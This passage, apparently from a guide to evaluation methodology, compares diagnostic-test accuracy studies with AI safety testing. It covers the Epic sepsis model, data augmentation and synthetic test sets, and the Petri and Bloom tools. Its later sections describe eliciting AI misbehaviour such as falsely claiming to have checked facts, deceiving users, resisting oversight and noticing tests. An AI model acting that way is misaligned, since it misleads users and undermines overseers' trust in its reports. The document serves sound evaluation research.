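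The analysis had firmer results for milder kinds of selection. The relative ratio was 1.5 for studies that didn't enrol patients consecutively and 1.6 for studies that collected their data retrospectively. A ratio of 1.5 would mean that the invented test, with its 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, really achieved about 88% and 94%. At a prevalence of 1%, its positive predictive value would be 13% instead of 15%, a difference few doctors would notice. With a ratio of 4.9, the true sensitivity and specificity would be nearer 80% and 90%, and the positive predictive value about 7.5%. The invented example's ratio of 13 is higher than either average, but some real cases are as extreme. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* cites a meta-analysis of magnetic resonance imaging for ruptured breast implants, in which accuracy was 14 times higher in the studies of patients with symptoms.

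Selection can also make a test look worse. In the 2006 analysis, studies that chose patients because a doctor had referred them for the test, rather than because of their symptoms, had a relative ratio of 0.5. The researchers guessed that doctors treat the obvious cases without ordering the test and never order it for people who are probably well, so these studies leave out the easy patients, both sick and well. A grader would also look worse if a developer checked it only on replies that human reviewers had disagreed about.

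### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals have since had a similar experience with software that predicts illness. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic released a model that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUROC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

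*External validation* means testing a model on patients from a place or period not used to build it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, including 2,552 in which patients developed sepsis. The model's AUROC was 0.63. With the alert set at a score of 6, it flagged 6,971 stays but missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, for a sensitivity of 33% and a positive predictive value of 12%. Doctors had often noticed the sepsis first, and the model flagged only 183 sepsis patients who hadn't already received antibiotics in time.

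Spectrum bias probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study. One of the researchers, quoted in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used billing codes to define sepsis, which he considered imprecise. In effect, the two sides were using different graders. The model also took antibiotic orders as an input, so it could partly "predict" sepsis from a doctor's existing suspicion of it.

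The sepsis model's performance at other hospitals ranged from useless to fair, with AUROCs from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals in a review by Patel and colleagues. The review also covers Epic's other models, with 22 studies and over 2.3 million patients in total, and compares the company's own figures with pooled outside results.

| What the model predicts | AUROC reported by Epic | Pooled AUROC in outside studies |
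|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Sepsis | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Need for end-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |

All five models did worse in outside testing, but the deterioration model lost almost nothing, while the missed-appointment model lost more than half of its advantage over chance. Nobody could have predicted from Epic's figures which models would decline most. Even the pooled figures are a poor guide to performance at any one hospital, because nearly all the variation between sites came from real differences rather than sampling noise.

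Models from other developers show a similar spread. *Before Sepsis Strikes*, a review of AI models that predict sepsis after abdominal surgery, found an independent evaluation in only 15 of 45 studies. One model's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.60 on outside patients, while another's fell only from 0.738 to 0.730. *Early Warning Systems for Acute Kidney Injury Prediction Before Clinical Onset* found that outside results were equal to or lower than the developers' own in every study that gave both, except one with a small group of children.

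Epic replaced the sepsis model in 2022, and the new version has done much better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey et al., 2026) followed 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems and found AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.92, in line with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic reported. All four systems had first tuned the model on their own past patients, so the study can't show how it performs without this tuning. False alarms are still common. With the cut-off set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 13% and 26% of the flagged patients had sepsis.

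The 60% sensitivity figure also leaves out some patients. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if no blood count is available, and the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour and had no blood count. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. Counting them as missed would lower the sensitivity there from 60% to about 42%.

### Four remedies and what each one assumes

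The most direct remedy is *consecutive enrolment*. Researchers take every patient who arrives with certain symptoms, in order, and give each of them both the new test and the examination that settles the diagnosis. The sample then includes mild cases and look-alike conditions in their natural proportions. It must be large, though. At a prevalence of 1%, researchers must enrol 10,000 people to find 100 who are ill. The result also holds only while the same kinds of patients keep coming, so the test's accuracy will change if a screening programme starts sending people without symptoms. A random sample of a model's traffic also contains cases in their natural proportions, and its results also depend on the mix staying the same. That assumption is less safe for models, because attackers look for requests that get past a safeguard, while patients don't choose their symptoms.

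External validation shows whether a test is still accurate in a new place. It doesn't correct any loss of accuracy, and it supports a forecast for a third place only if that place resembles the second in its patients, its cut-off and its definition of the disease. The cut-off alone can make the forecast wrong. To catch 60% of sepsis cases with Epic's new model, Michigan had to set the alert at a score of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Atlanta had to set it at 37. Michigan would have caught far fewer cases with Emory's setting.

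The diagnosis must also be independent of the test. Wong and colleagues counted an infection as suspected when doctors ordered both a culture and antibiotics, and they acknowledge that an alert might prompt those orders and so be counted as correct. They found no rise in recorded sepsis after the new model was introduced, which suggests that the effect was small. Many models get less scrutiny than this. The survey of developers in *external validation impact assessment and clinical utilization* (2025) found 17 models that doctors had used in practice, only 4 of which had been externally validated.

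*Recalibration* adjusts a model's predicted risks to match what happens at a new site. The usual method works on the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where *p* is the predicted risk:

new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

The constant *a* moves all the risks up or down, and *b* spreads them out or draws them together. *External validation and updating of NTCP models for radiation pneumonitis* tested a model that predicts lung inflammation after radiotherapy on 100 patients from elsewhere. The model ranked patients as well as before, with an AUROC of 0.718 compared with 0.708 originally, but its predicted risks were much too high. The error was equivalent to an *a* of −1.04 with *b* left at 1, so a patient with a predicted risk of 50% had an actual risk of about 26%.

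Recalibration works if the model still ranks patients well and only the level or spread of its predicted risks is wrong. It can't improve the ranking, because the formula keeps everyone in the same order as long as *b* is positive. The first Epic sepsis model would still have scored 0.63 at Michigan after recalibration. The relation between predicted and real risk must also hold until the next adjustment. In *Validation of a prognostic model for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD)*, the model ranked more recent patients well, but their real odds of the outcome were about a third higher than it predicted. Correcting a safety test's score by the ratio seen in earlier models is a crude recalibration with the same weaknesses.

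*Adjustment for the mix of patients* is reweighting with finer strata. Suppose the invented test detects 90% of severe cases and 65% of mild ones, and that 80% of the ill people in the clinic have mild cases. Its sensitivity there will be 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 65%, or 70%, as shown in the last column of the first table. So researchers can predict the second fall if they measured accuracy separately in each group, know each group's share in the clinic, and can safely assume that accuracy within each group is the same in both places. The effect of a change in prevalence is often easier to predict. A later study of the first sepsis model at Michigan found a positive predictive value of 8%, down from 12%, in patients who had sepsis less often (4.9% against 6.6%). Putting the lower prevalence into the formula, with the earlier sensitivity and specificity, gives 9%, so the change in prevalence accounts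 for most of the drop.

If the original study included no mild cases, it can't provide the 65% detection rate for them, and synthetic patients modelled on the severe cases can't be relied on to supply it. Testing a few real mild cases would help a great deal. If researchers tested 40 and detected 26, the 95% interval for mild cases would run from about 50% to 80%, and the estimate for the whole clinic from about 58% to 82%. That range is wide, but it rules out the 90% from the original study.

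## How small clinical datasets are augmented, and what it gains

A hospital can take years to find forty more patients with mild cases of a rare disease. Researchers therefore often make extra cases from the ones they have, a practice called *augmentation*. They alter existing records, blend them, or fit a statistical model to them and sample from it.

Some researchers add synthetic patients to a diagnostic model's training data, and others add them to its test data. Synthetic patients used for training can be unrealistic, as long as a test on real patients shows that they improve the model's diagnoses. But if the synthetic patients in a test set are easier to diagnose than real ones, the measured accuracy will be too high, and nothing in the test will reveal the error.

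### Making a new patient from old ones

The simplest method is to change an image or recording in a way that shouldn't affect the diagnosis. A researcher rotates a photograph of a mole, crops it or changes its brightness, and gives each new version the original diagnosis. For a heartbeat recording, the researcher might start the trace slightly later or add a little electrical noise. The model then learns to ignore these differences.

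Which changes are safe depends on the disease. A photograph of a mole can safely be rotated, but flipping a chest X-ray left to right puts the heart on the wrong side, which is a real and rare condition. Changing the colours makes sense for microscope slides, because hospitals stain tissue differently, but on a photograph of a rash it could remove the redness a doctor would look for. These changes also don't suit tables of patient records. Liu, El Kababji and colleagues (2025) explain in *Augmenting small tabular health data for training prognostic ensemble machine learning models* that the columns of such a table are often related, and that flipping it or randomly changing its values can destroy those relationships.

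For tables, many researchers use SMOTE, the synthetic minority over-sampling technique, which Chawla, Bowyer and colleagues introduced in *SMOTE* (2002). It enlarges whichever group is rare, such as the patients with cancer. Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026), in *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic*, counted 34,416 works that cite it, half of them from outside computer science. The researcher takes a patient from the rare group, finds the five most similar patients in the same group, picks one of them at random, and places a new patient somewhere on the straight line between the two:

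x_new = xᵢ + λ(xⱼ − xᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the list of measurements for the first patient, xⱼ is the list for the chosen neighbour, and λ is a random number between 0 and 1.

For example, two women have malignant ovarian tumours. One is 38 with a tumour 60 mm across, and the other is 46 with a tumour 100 mm across. If λ comes out as 0.25, the synthetic patient is 38 + 0.25 × 8 = 40 years old, and her tumour measures 60 + 0.25 × 40 = 70 mm. The researcher labels this tumour malignant.

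Copying the real patients would also enlarge the group, but a model trained on copies can memorise those few patients. Chawla and colleagues compared copying with SMOTE on mammography data, using decision trees, which classify patients by a series of yes-or-no questions. With heavy copying, the trees grew much larger than with SMOTE and were worse at recognising the rare class.

SMOTE relies on the assumption that anyone whose measurements fall between those of two patients with a disease also has it. This can be false. For example, overactive and underactive thyroids are both diseased, but a thyroid halfway between them is healthy. Choosing near neighbours makes such mistakes less likely, though in a group of twelve patients even the nearest may be far away. The choice of units also affects which patients are nearest. The two women differ by 8 years and 40 mm, so tumour size dominates the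 distance between them. If the researcher had recorded size in centimetres, age would dominate. Counts also need correcting, because the midpoint between a tumour with no growths on it and one with three has one and a half growths, which is impossible.

A *generative model* is more flexible. It estimates how all the variables occur together, and researchers then draw new records from that estimate. A Bayesian network, for example, maps which variables depend on which. To create a patient record, the program might draw an age, then a tumour size typical of that age, then a diagnosis typical of both. A *generative adversarial network* trains two programs against each other. One produces fake records, and the other learns to distinguish them from real ones. *Diffusion models*, now common for images, start from random noise and remove it in steps until a picture remains. Many generative models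 accept conditions, so a researcher can request a hundred X-rays of women with fluid in the lungs. Researchers who use these records assume that the model has learned the true pattern of the data, even for rare groups, where it had the fewest examples.

### Adding made-up patients to the training data

Researchers often use SMOTE to make the rare group as large as the common one, but this can make a model's predicted risks badly wrong. In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022) trained models to predict whether an ovarian tumour was malignant. They used data from 2,695 women, 518 of whom had malignant tumours, and tested the models on another 674 women. They trained on the original data and on data balanced by discarding benign cases, copying malignant ones or applying SMOTE. The models ranked patients about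 equally well whichever data they were trained on, with AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.80, but balancing made the predicted risks much too high. For one model trained with SMOTE, the error was equivalent to an *a* of −1.32 in the recalibration formula, so a woman with a predicted risk of 50% had an actual risk of about 21%.

The balancing explains the size of this error. The odds of malignancy were 518 to 2,177, or about 0.24, in the original data and 1 in the balanced data, which is 4.2 times as high. A model trained on the balanced data will raise every patient's predicted odds by roughly that factor. The logarithm of 4.2 is 1.44, near the middle of the 1.32 to 1.50 range of errors that the researchers found.

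Balancing the data helped the models catch more malignant tumours, but van den Goorbergh and colleagues got much the same improvement by lowering the risk cut-off. With the original data and a cut-off of 50%, the models caught only about 30% of malignant tumours. Sensitivity rose to between 69% and 75% when the researchers either balanced the data or lowered the cut-off to 19%, the share of malignant tumours in the training data. Lowering the cut-off did this without changing the predicted risks.

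Their models were simple, based on logistic regression, but Intharah and colleagues similarly conclude from other independent studies that the gains from SMOTE and its variants shrink when researchers use stronger models and tune the cut-off. Researchers who invent new variants report better results, with their variants beating the original SMOTE in 79% of comparisons, excluding ties, but they also chose what to compare.

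Generated images have a better record. In *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024) trained diffusion models on medical images, added the generated images to the real training data, and tested the resulting diagnostic models on images from elsewhere. The first task was to detect breast cancer that had spread to lymph nodes, using 455,954 labelled pieces of microscope slides from five hospitals, two of which the researchers kept out of training. On 85,054 pieces from one of those two, combining generated images with colour changes raised accuracy by 48.5% relative to a model with no augmentation, but by 3.2% relative to a model trained with colour changes alone. The colour changes by themselves must therefore have raised accuracy by about 44%, so most of the gain came from a simple, well-understood assumption about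 staining.

For chest X-rays, the researchers trained on 201,055 images and tested on 17,723 from another dataset. The average AUROC for five conditions rose by 5.2% in relative terms, and the gap in performance between men and women shrank by 44.6%. The generator had seen no images from the test dataset, so this was a fairly demanding test.

The most dramatic result came from photographs of skin. The researchers had 16,530 American cases and cut one sex to at most 100 training examples. Adding generated images then raised the share of dangerous conditions that the model caught in 6,639 Australian photographs by 63.5%. This number somewhat overstates the benefit of generated images. The model without them was weak partly because the researchers had cut its data on one sex, which was over-represented in the Australian photographs. The generator had also trained on unlabelled Australian photographs,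 so some of the gain came from extra real images of the test population. A hospital with many unlabelled images could use the same approach, but one with no images from the new population shouldn't expect the same gain.

Much of the evidence on augmenting small tables of health records comes from Khaled El Emam's group in Ottawa. Liu and colleagues in that group augmented seven small datasets and trained boosted trees, a common type of model that sums the predictions of many small decision trees. The table shows four of the seven results.

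| Dataset | Patients or images | AUROC, original data | AUROC, with copies | AUROC, with generated records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of cervical images | 92 | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Breast cancer in Portugal | 116 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Survival after lung surgery | 470 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Hot flashes after breast cancer | 360 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

Across all seven datasets, adding generated records raised the AUROC by an average of 15.6% in relative terms. This is probably an overestimate, because for each dataset the researchers tried four types of generator and many amounts of generated data, from 7 records to a million, and reported the combination with the highest AUROC. With 92 cases, some combinations will look good by chance. Copying real records also worked surprisingly well on some datasets, and on the lung surgery data it worked better than every generator.

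Liu and colleagues attribute the gains to greater diversity in the generated data. By their own measure, though, the generated records were less diverse than plain copies in two of the seven datasets, and the model still improved in both. In a larger and more useful experiment, they drew small samples from 13 big datasets. Augmentation was more likely to help when the original model performed poorly and the data contained categories with many possible values, such as drug names. The benefit disappeared above about 650 records in one simple dataset but lasted to about 3,000 in a more complex one.

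*An Evaluation of Pretrained Generative Models for Augmenting Small Health Data* (Huet-Dastarac, Dankar and colleagues, 2026), a newer study from the same group, has a stricter design. The researchers chose the amount of generated data using one set of 10,000 real records and measured the result on another. Data from a language model raised the AUROC of boosted trees by an average of 0.076 with 50 training records, but by only 0.008 with 350. They also tested TabPFN, a model pretrained on a huge number of artificial tables. Its AUROC rose by just 0.009 and 0.001 respectively, neither of which was statistically significant, but it still beat the augmented trees.

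For TabPFN, duplicating real patient records worked as well as generating new ones. The researchers conclude that most of the benefit comes from the larger sample size. But duplicates add no information about patients, so any gain from them must come from how the learning program responds to more rows. The study didn't compare duplication with generation for boosted trees, where the gains were larger, so it's unclear how much the generated records themselves contributed there.

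### Adding made-up patients to the test data

Suppose a hospital has 2,000 test patients, of whom 20 belong to a minority group. If a model diagnoses 80% of that group correctly, an estimate from 20 patients has a standard error of 9 percentage points, so the hospital could easily measure 70% or 90%.

In *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?*, van Breugel, Imrie and colleagues (2023) fit a generative model to the entire test set, generate many synthetic patients from the small group, and measure the diagnostic model's accuracy on them. The researchers acknowledge that this adds no new information, but it lets them use data from the other 1,980 patients to estimate accuracy on the small group. If age and blood pressure are related in the same way in every group, the generative model can learn that relationship from all the patients and apply it to the small group.

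The hospital would exchange random error for systematic error. If the generated patients give estimates that average 4 points too high and vary by 3 points between test sets, the typical error is √(4² + 3²), or 5 points, which is better than 9. But with 500 real patients from the minority, the standard error would be only 1.8 points, and the hospital would do better without the generated ones.

Van Breugel and colleagues tested the method on five medical and financial datasets, using a large set of real records to establish the right answers. Generated records usually gave more accurate estimates for small groups than the real test records alone. For groups defined by two features at once, such as young women, the average error fell by about two-fifths. Combining real and generated records helped most consistently.

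The result depended heavily on the type of generator. On census data, two of the three types gave accuracy estimates that were off by 16 to 38 percentage points for every racial group. The best type was off by no more than 3 points for four of the five groups, but by 17.6 points for a group that made up 9% of the data. The test set had 2,100 people, so it should have included about 190 from that group, enough to estimate the accuracy to within about 5 points without synthetic data.

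The same researchers also used generated patients to forecast how accurate several models would be on British patients. The models predicted death among American men with prostate cancer. The researchers took a few features from the British data, such as age, and used a generator trained on Americans to fill in the rest. The resulting accuracy estimates were off by 2.3 percentage points on average. Assuming that the American accuracy would hold in Britain gave an average error of 25.8 points, and reweighting the American patients to match the British features gave 18.0.

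The method assumes that men who are alike on the known features are also alike, on average, in everything else, whichever country they live in. When the researchers knew only one feature of the British patients, this assumption was false and the estimate was poor. The estimate improved as they added features, up to four. They had also balanced both datasets so that half of the patients in each had died, although 94% survived in the full American data. The forecast was therefore not tested on populations with different death rates, which might occur in real use.

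Van Breugel and colleagues measure how uncertain an estimate is by training several generators and comparing the estimates they produce. For groups with fewer than ten real patients, the resulting intervals were 10 to 20 percentage points wide, and the researchers advise collecting more data. Wide intervals are a useful warning, but an estimate with a narrow interval can still be wrong, because generators fitted to the same patients can all have the same error.

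Training and testing a model on output from one generator is also risky, because the model can do well by learning the generator's errors. *Synthetic data, real errors* (2023) shows that this biases the estimated accuracy, and recommends testing on the output of other generators if no real data is available. If researchers can still obtain diagnoses for more real patients, a better option is active testing, which means choosing the patients whose diagnoses would be most informative. *Using Synthetic Data to estimate the True Error* (2025) addresses the harder case of a small test set that researchers cannot expand.

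### Where the extra information comes from

Let θ be something a researcher wants to know, such as a model's accuracy on minority patients. Let D be the real data and S the records that a generator produces after fitting to D. If the generator used nothing else, then once D is known, S doesn't depend on θ at all:

P(S | D, θ) = P(S | D)

Anything the researcher could learn about θ from S was therefore already in D. Augmentation adds information only through an assumption, and only if the assumption is true. A thousand scans don't contain the fact that rotating a scan leaves the diagnosis unchanged, so the researcher has to supply it. When the assumption is false, as with the flipped chest X-ray, augmentation adds misinformation.

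Language models are trained on a great deal of medical text, so the synthetic patients they generate can reflect facts that aren't in a table of 50 records. Huet-Dastarac and colleagues found that boosted trees had a higher AUROC with data from language models than with data from generators trained only on the table, by 0.021 with 50 records and 0.011 with 350. A researcher who uses a language model this way is assuming, perhaps without noticing, that its training text describes the patients in question.

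Neither kind of generator can produce a type of patient that is missing from both the data and the assumptions. For example, melanoma sometimes grows under a nail. If a hospital has no photographs of this, a generator fitted to its data can vary the skin tone, lighting and position of the melanomas in the data, but it won't generate one under a nail. The diagnostic model might classify a million generated images perfectly and still miss every melanoma under a nail.

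For the same reason, the number of generated cases shouldn't be used as the sample size when calculating uncertainty about real patients. If a model makes no mistakes on 200 real patients, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.5% on its error rate. If it then makes none on 10,000 patients generated from those 200, the same formula gives 0.03%. That second bound is correct for patients the generator produces, but the bound for real patients is still 1.5% unless the hospital makes further assumptions.

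### Checking generated patients

Researchers should set aside some real patients for the test set before generating synthetic ones, but Intharah and colleagues estimate that 37% of studies that use SMOTE apply it before splitting the data into training and test sets. A synthetic patient in the test set may then lie between two patients in the training set, so the model is tested on a case very similar to those it was trained on. Researchers should also use separate real patients to choose the generator and the amount of synthetic data, as Huet-Dastarac and colleagues did.

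Some of the real test patients should come from another site. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* describes models that researchers had adjusted to work equally well for different groups of patients. The models did so on data like the training data but not on data from elsewhere, and a test at the original hospital would have missed this failure.

A generator may also copy its training data, especially if the training set was small. In their preprint, Ktena and colleagues (2023) had fewer than 50 melanoma images in the training data, and they show generated melanomas next to the most similar real ones. They measured similarity pixel by pixel, which could miss a copy that the generator had shifted or recoloured. A more systematic check is to measure the distance from each generated record to its nearest training record, then do the same for records of real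 patients kept out of training. If the generated records are much closer to the training records, the generator is partly copying.

Researchers can find impossible combinations with simple rules, such as that nobody leaves hospital before being admitted. *Magnitude and Impact of Hallucinations in Tabular Synthetic Health Data* (Pilgram, El Kababji and colleagues, 2025) calls the false records that generators produce "hallucinations", a term borrowed from language models. Huet-Dastarac and colleagues cite earlier work in which records unlike any in the real population were common but didn't necessarily make predictions worse. Such records may therefore be tolerable in a training set, but in a test set each one counts towards the result.

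Experts can judge whether the remaining cases look right. In the preprint, dermatologists found only half of the generated skin images good enough to diagnose. Their first diagnosis was correct for 56% of generated images, close to the 54% that dermatologists achieved on a set of real ones. The usable images therefore show the intended diseases, but they may show them too clearly. Ktena and colleagues suspect that generated images helped their models because they are more typical examples of each disease than real photographs are. If so, a test set made of them would be too easy and suffer from spectrum bias, even though the same images were good for training.

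### What carries over to safety test cases

A synthetic patient's diagnosis is an assumption, because there is nobody to examine. A safety tester, by contrast, can run the model on a new request adapted from an old one and see whether the model fails again. The tester still has to assume that the grading criteria apply to the new request and that real users would send it. To predict a failure rate, the tester must also assume how often they would send it.

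| Step in medicine | Equivalent for safety cases | Assumption needed |
|---|---|---|
| Rotating or recolouring an image | Changing the wording, names or language of a request | The right response is still the same |
| Interpolating between two patients | Combining the topic of one case with the circumstances of another | The combination makes sense and occurs in real use |
| Sampling from a fitted generator | Having a language model write cases like those in the set | The new cases are as varied and as difficult as real ones |
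| Filling in patients from a few known features | Generating cases to match the known mix of languages and topics in traffic | Requests alike in language and topic are alike in everything else that affects failure |

Rewording is the safest of these, but it needs as much care as flipping an X-ray. If a tester changes "I'm a nurse" to "I'm a student" in a question about a fatal dose, the right answer may change too. Strict interpolation doesn't work on text, because there is no point halfway between two sentences. A program can turn sentences into lists of numbers and average them, but the average may not correspond to anything a person would write.

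Balancing the training data damages graders too. Suppose a developer trains a grader on a set where half the responses are failures, then uses it on traffic where 1 in 1,000 responses is a failure. The odds of failure were 1 in training and are 1 to 999 in real use, so the developer should divide the grader's odds by 999. A response that the grader rates as 90% likely to be a failure then has about a 0.9% chance of being one. This assumes that failures look the same in training and in real use, and that harmless responses do too.

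Of these clinical practices, holding back real cases needs the fewest changes to work in safety evaluation. A developer using generated requests to estimate the failure rate in Hausa, for instance, could keep 50 real Hausa requests away from whoever writes the new ones. If the model fails 4% of the generated requests but 5 of the 50 real ones, the developer has reason to doubt the 4% estimate, because a true rate of 4% would produce five or more failures in 50 requests only about one time in twenty.

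## Writing and generating new safety test cases

Safety testers who need more cases can write them. They describe the behaviour, list the ways in which real cases differ, find the combinations missing from the evaluation set, and generate cases to fill those gaps. They then remove duplicates, ask people to check the remaining cases, and see whether the new cases change the estimated failure rate. Language models have made generating cases so easy that testers are tempted to skimp on the last three steps.

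### Describing the behaviour and finding the gaps

In *Petri Bloom*, Meridian Labs, a non-profit that maintains evaluation tools, recommends that testers describe what an evaluator would observe in a transcript, when it counts, and the concrete ways it might happen. For example, "dishonesty" would be too vague for generating cases in which an assistant tells a user it has checked a fact when it has not. A usable description would be that the assistant claims or implies that it searched for, read or calculated something during the conversation, but the transcript contains no such step. An answer that the assistant openly gives from memory doesn't count.

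The description should also separate mild failures from serious ones. Falsely claiming to have checked a film's running time matters less than falsely claiming to have checked whether two drugs are safe together. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, a guide for researchers seeking its grants, calls for cases at several levels of severity and a rubric for distinguishing them, so that researchers can report results for each level.

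Next, the tester lists the ways real cases vary. This list should come from traffic samples, complaints and incident reports, because a list drawn from the existing test set will reproduce that set's gaps.

| Dimension | Possible values for false claims of checking |
|---|---|
| Topic | Medicine, law, money, travel, software, schoolwork, news, shopping |
| User | Expert, beginner, someone in a hurry, someone who doubts the answer |
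| Language | English, Spanish, Hindi, Arabic, Hausa |
| Length | One message, about ten, about a hundred |
| Tools | None, web search, files and a command line |
| Stakes | Trivial, costly, dangerous |

These values make 8 × 4 × 5 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 4,320 combinations, so a set of 400 cases leaves at least 3,920 of them empty. The tester doesn't need to fill them all. A common compromise in software testing is to include every *pair* of values in at least one case. There are 272 pairs, and each case contains 15 of them. The tester needs at least 40 cases, because eight topics and five languages form 40 pairs and each case covers only one of these. A program can usually find a set not much larger than that.

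Pairwise coverage would find a failure that occurs whenever the assistant uses web search in Hausa, but it could miss one that also requires a conversation of a hundred messages. The tester should therefore use the remaining cases for the combinations with the most traffic or the worst possible harm.

### What each way of making cases can reach

Rewording takes the least effort of any method. Paraphrasing or translating a seed case changes its wording or language but leaves the situation the same. For example, a question about an American tax form can be translated into Hausa, but few Hausa speakers would ask it. Anthropic points out that the region can also change what counts as a good response. A helpline number that is useful to a person in crisis in one country may be useless in another.

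A tester can write a new case by combining the topic from one existing case, the user from another and the tools from a third. This covers combinations that no existing case tests, but only of topics, users and tools that someone has already listed. Bloom, the tool that Meridian Labs documents, automates a simple version by adding variations to each scenario. One built-in variation changes an unimportant detail, such as a name, and another adds distress or time pressure. Testers can also define their own variations, such as a user who claims to be a manager and gives orders.

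A language model can also write new situations from the description alone. In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic had models write 154 sets of test questions, mostly short ones that the tested model answered by choosing an option. Models now write full scenarios with characters, files and standing instructions, and they can reach values that the tester didn't list. They are still likely to write what is typical. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) reports that models were not particularly good at inventing a scenario's main details and strategy from scratch, but were effective at turning one instruction into a set of similar ones. Newer models may be better at inventing scenarios, which a tester can check by asking for a hundred and counting the different plots.

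A written prompt supplies only the start of a conversation, and many failures appear later. For example, an assistant may admit in its first reply that it is guessing, then, after the user presses it, claim in its sixth that it checked. To find such failures, developers use a second model that plays the user, reacts to what the tested model does, and makes up results for the tested model's tool calls.

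### Petri and Bloom

Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, is a widely used tool of this kind. A person writes a *seed instruction*, usually a few sentences about a scenario and what to look for. A model called the auditor then writes the tested model's standing instructions, invents its tools and holds the conversation. If an approach fails, the auditor can go back to an earlier point and try another. A third model, the judge, scores the transcript for dozens of behaviors, such as deceiving the user or resisting oversight.

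The seed instructions determine what Petri can find. The first version came with 111, and Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) has 181. To write them, the developers brainstorm widely, partly from real incidents, then discard redundant or unclear ideas. They try the drafts on a few models, read the transcripts and revise. They suggest including an older model such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which misbehaves more readily and so shows whether a scenario can produce the behaviour. This is a sensible way to find failures, but it will make the older model's score on the finished set misleadingly bad.

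In May 2026 Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, as Mitchell (2026) reported in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*. Petri's third version, released at the same time, separates the auditor from the tested model so that users can modify each separately. It also incorporates Bloom, another tool built by Anthropic. According to Anthropic, Petri surveys many kinds of behaviour, while Bloom examines a chosen one in depth.

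*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes four stages. First, a model reads a description of the behaviour and any example transcripts, and works out how the behaviour arises and why it matters. Next, it writes detailed scenarios meant to produce the behaviour. An agent then acts out each scenario with the tested model, and a judge scores every transcript from 1 to 10. The usual summary measure is the *elicitation rate*, the share of transcripts that score 7 or more.

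The current version keeps these stages but uses Petri's auditor and judge to run the conversations. The tester can edit the scenarios before running them and choose between plain conversation and an agent mode that gives the tested model one to five simulated tools. The judge also scores how realistic each scenario was and whether the tested model seemed aware of the test.

An elicitation rate of 20% means that an agent trying to produce the behaviour succeeded in a fifth of the scenarios written for that purpose, so it doesn't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in deployment. Anthropic likewise considers Petri's scores meaningful mainly for comparing models, because their absolute level depends on how many of the seed instructions could plausibly produce the behaviour, and that number is largely arbitrary.

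The evidence that Bloom measures what it should is decent but limited. Gupta and colleagues instructed models to show ten odd behaviours, such as flattering the user or growing steadily more peppy, and compared each with the same model without the instruction. Bloom clearly separated the two versions for nine of the ten behaviours. The exception was self-promotion, but the researchers read the transcripts and found that the uninstructed model promoted itself about as much. This design resembles the medical studies that compared severe cases with healthy volunteers. It shows that Bloom can detect behaviour a model has been told to display, but subtle or occasional misbehaviour is harder to detect.

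The researchers also scored 40 transcripts by hand. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, had a rank correlation of 0.86 with their scores, where 1 means the judge and the humans ranked the transcripts identically. A judge could achieve this while scoring every transcript two points too high, which would push many over the threshold of 7. This is less worrying because the judge and the humans agreed best at the top and bottom of the scale. The results come from the 2025 version of Bloom and its models, so a team using the current version with a different judge should repeat the check.

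According to Gupta and colleagues, Bloom is also a poor choice when the grade depends on an objective fact that the judge may be unable to establish, such as whether a complicated program works. It should work well for testing whether a model falsely claims to have checked something, since the judge only has to see whether the check is missing.

### Starting from real transcripts

In a Petri or Bloom scenario, one model generates nearly everything the tested model sees. Developers can instead start with a real session and change or continue it, as Anthropic does with some of its internal transcripts. According to Business Standard's account of Anthropic's 2026 risk report, the company plans to keep developing such scenarios, but also to rely on evidence that doesn't depend on realistic tests, such as results from monitoring models after release.

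*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) compares several ways to use transcripts of past sessions. Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos 5 began from selected internal sessions of Claude Code, its coding agent. LURE replays a real session and adds one safety-relevant request at the end. Continuation audits, the paper's own method, start from public coding sessions in which nothing had gone wrong, and an auditor then takes over.

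These methods capture details that a generator would be unlikely to write, such as half-finished files, abandoned plans and a user who changed her mind forty messages ago. They can't cover kinds of work for which the developer has no transcripts. Each scenario is realistic, but the mix of scenarios doesn't show how common each situation is in deployment, because people who use Claude Code inside Anthropic presumably differ from its customers, and someone picked which of their sessions to use. Deployment simulation avoids this sampling problem by starting from a representative sample of conversations.

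### Removing duplicates and counting what is left

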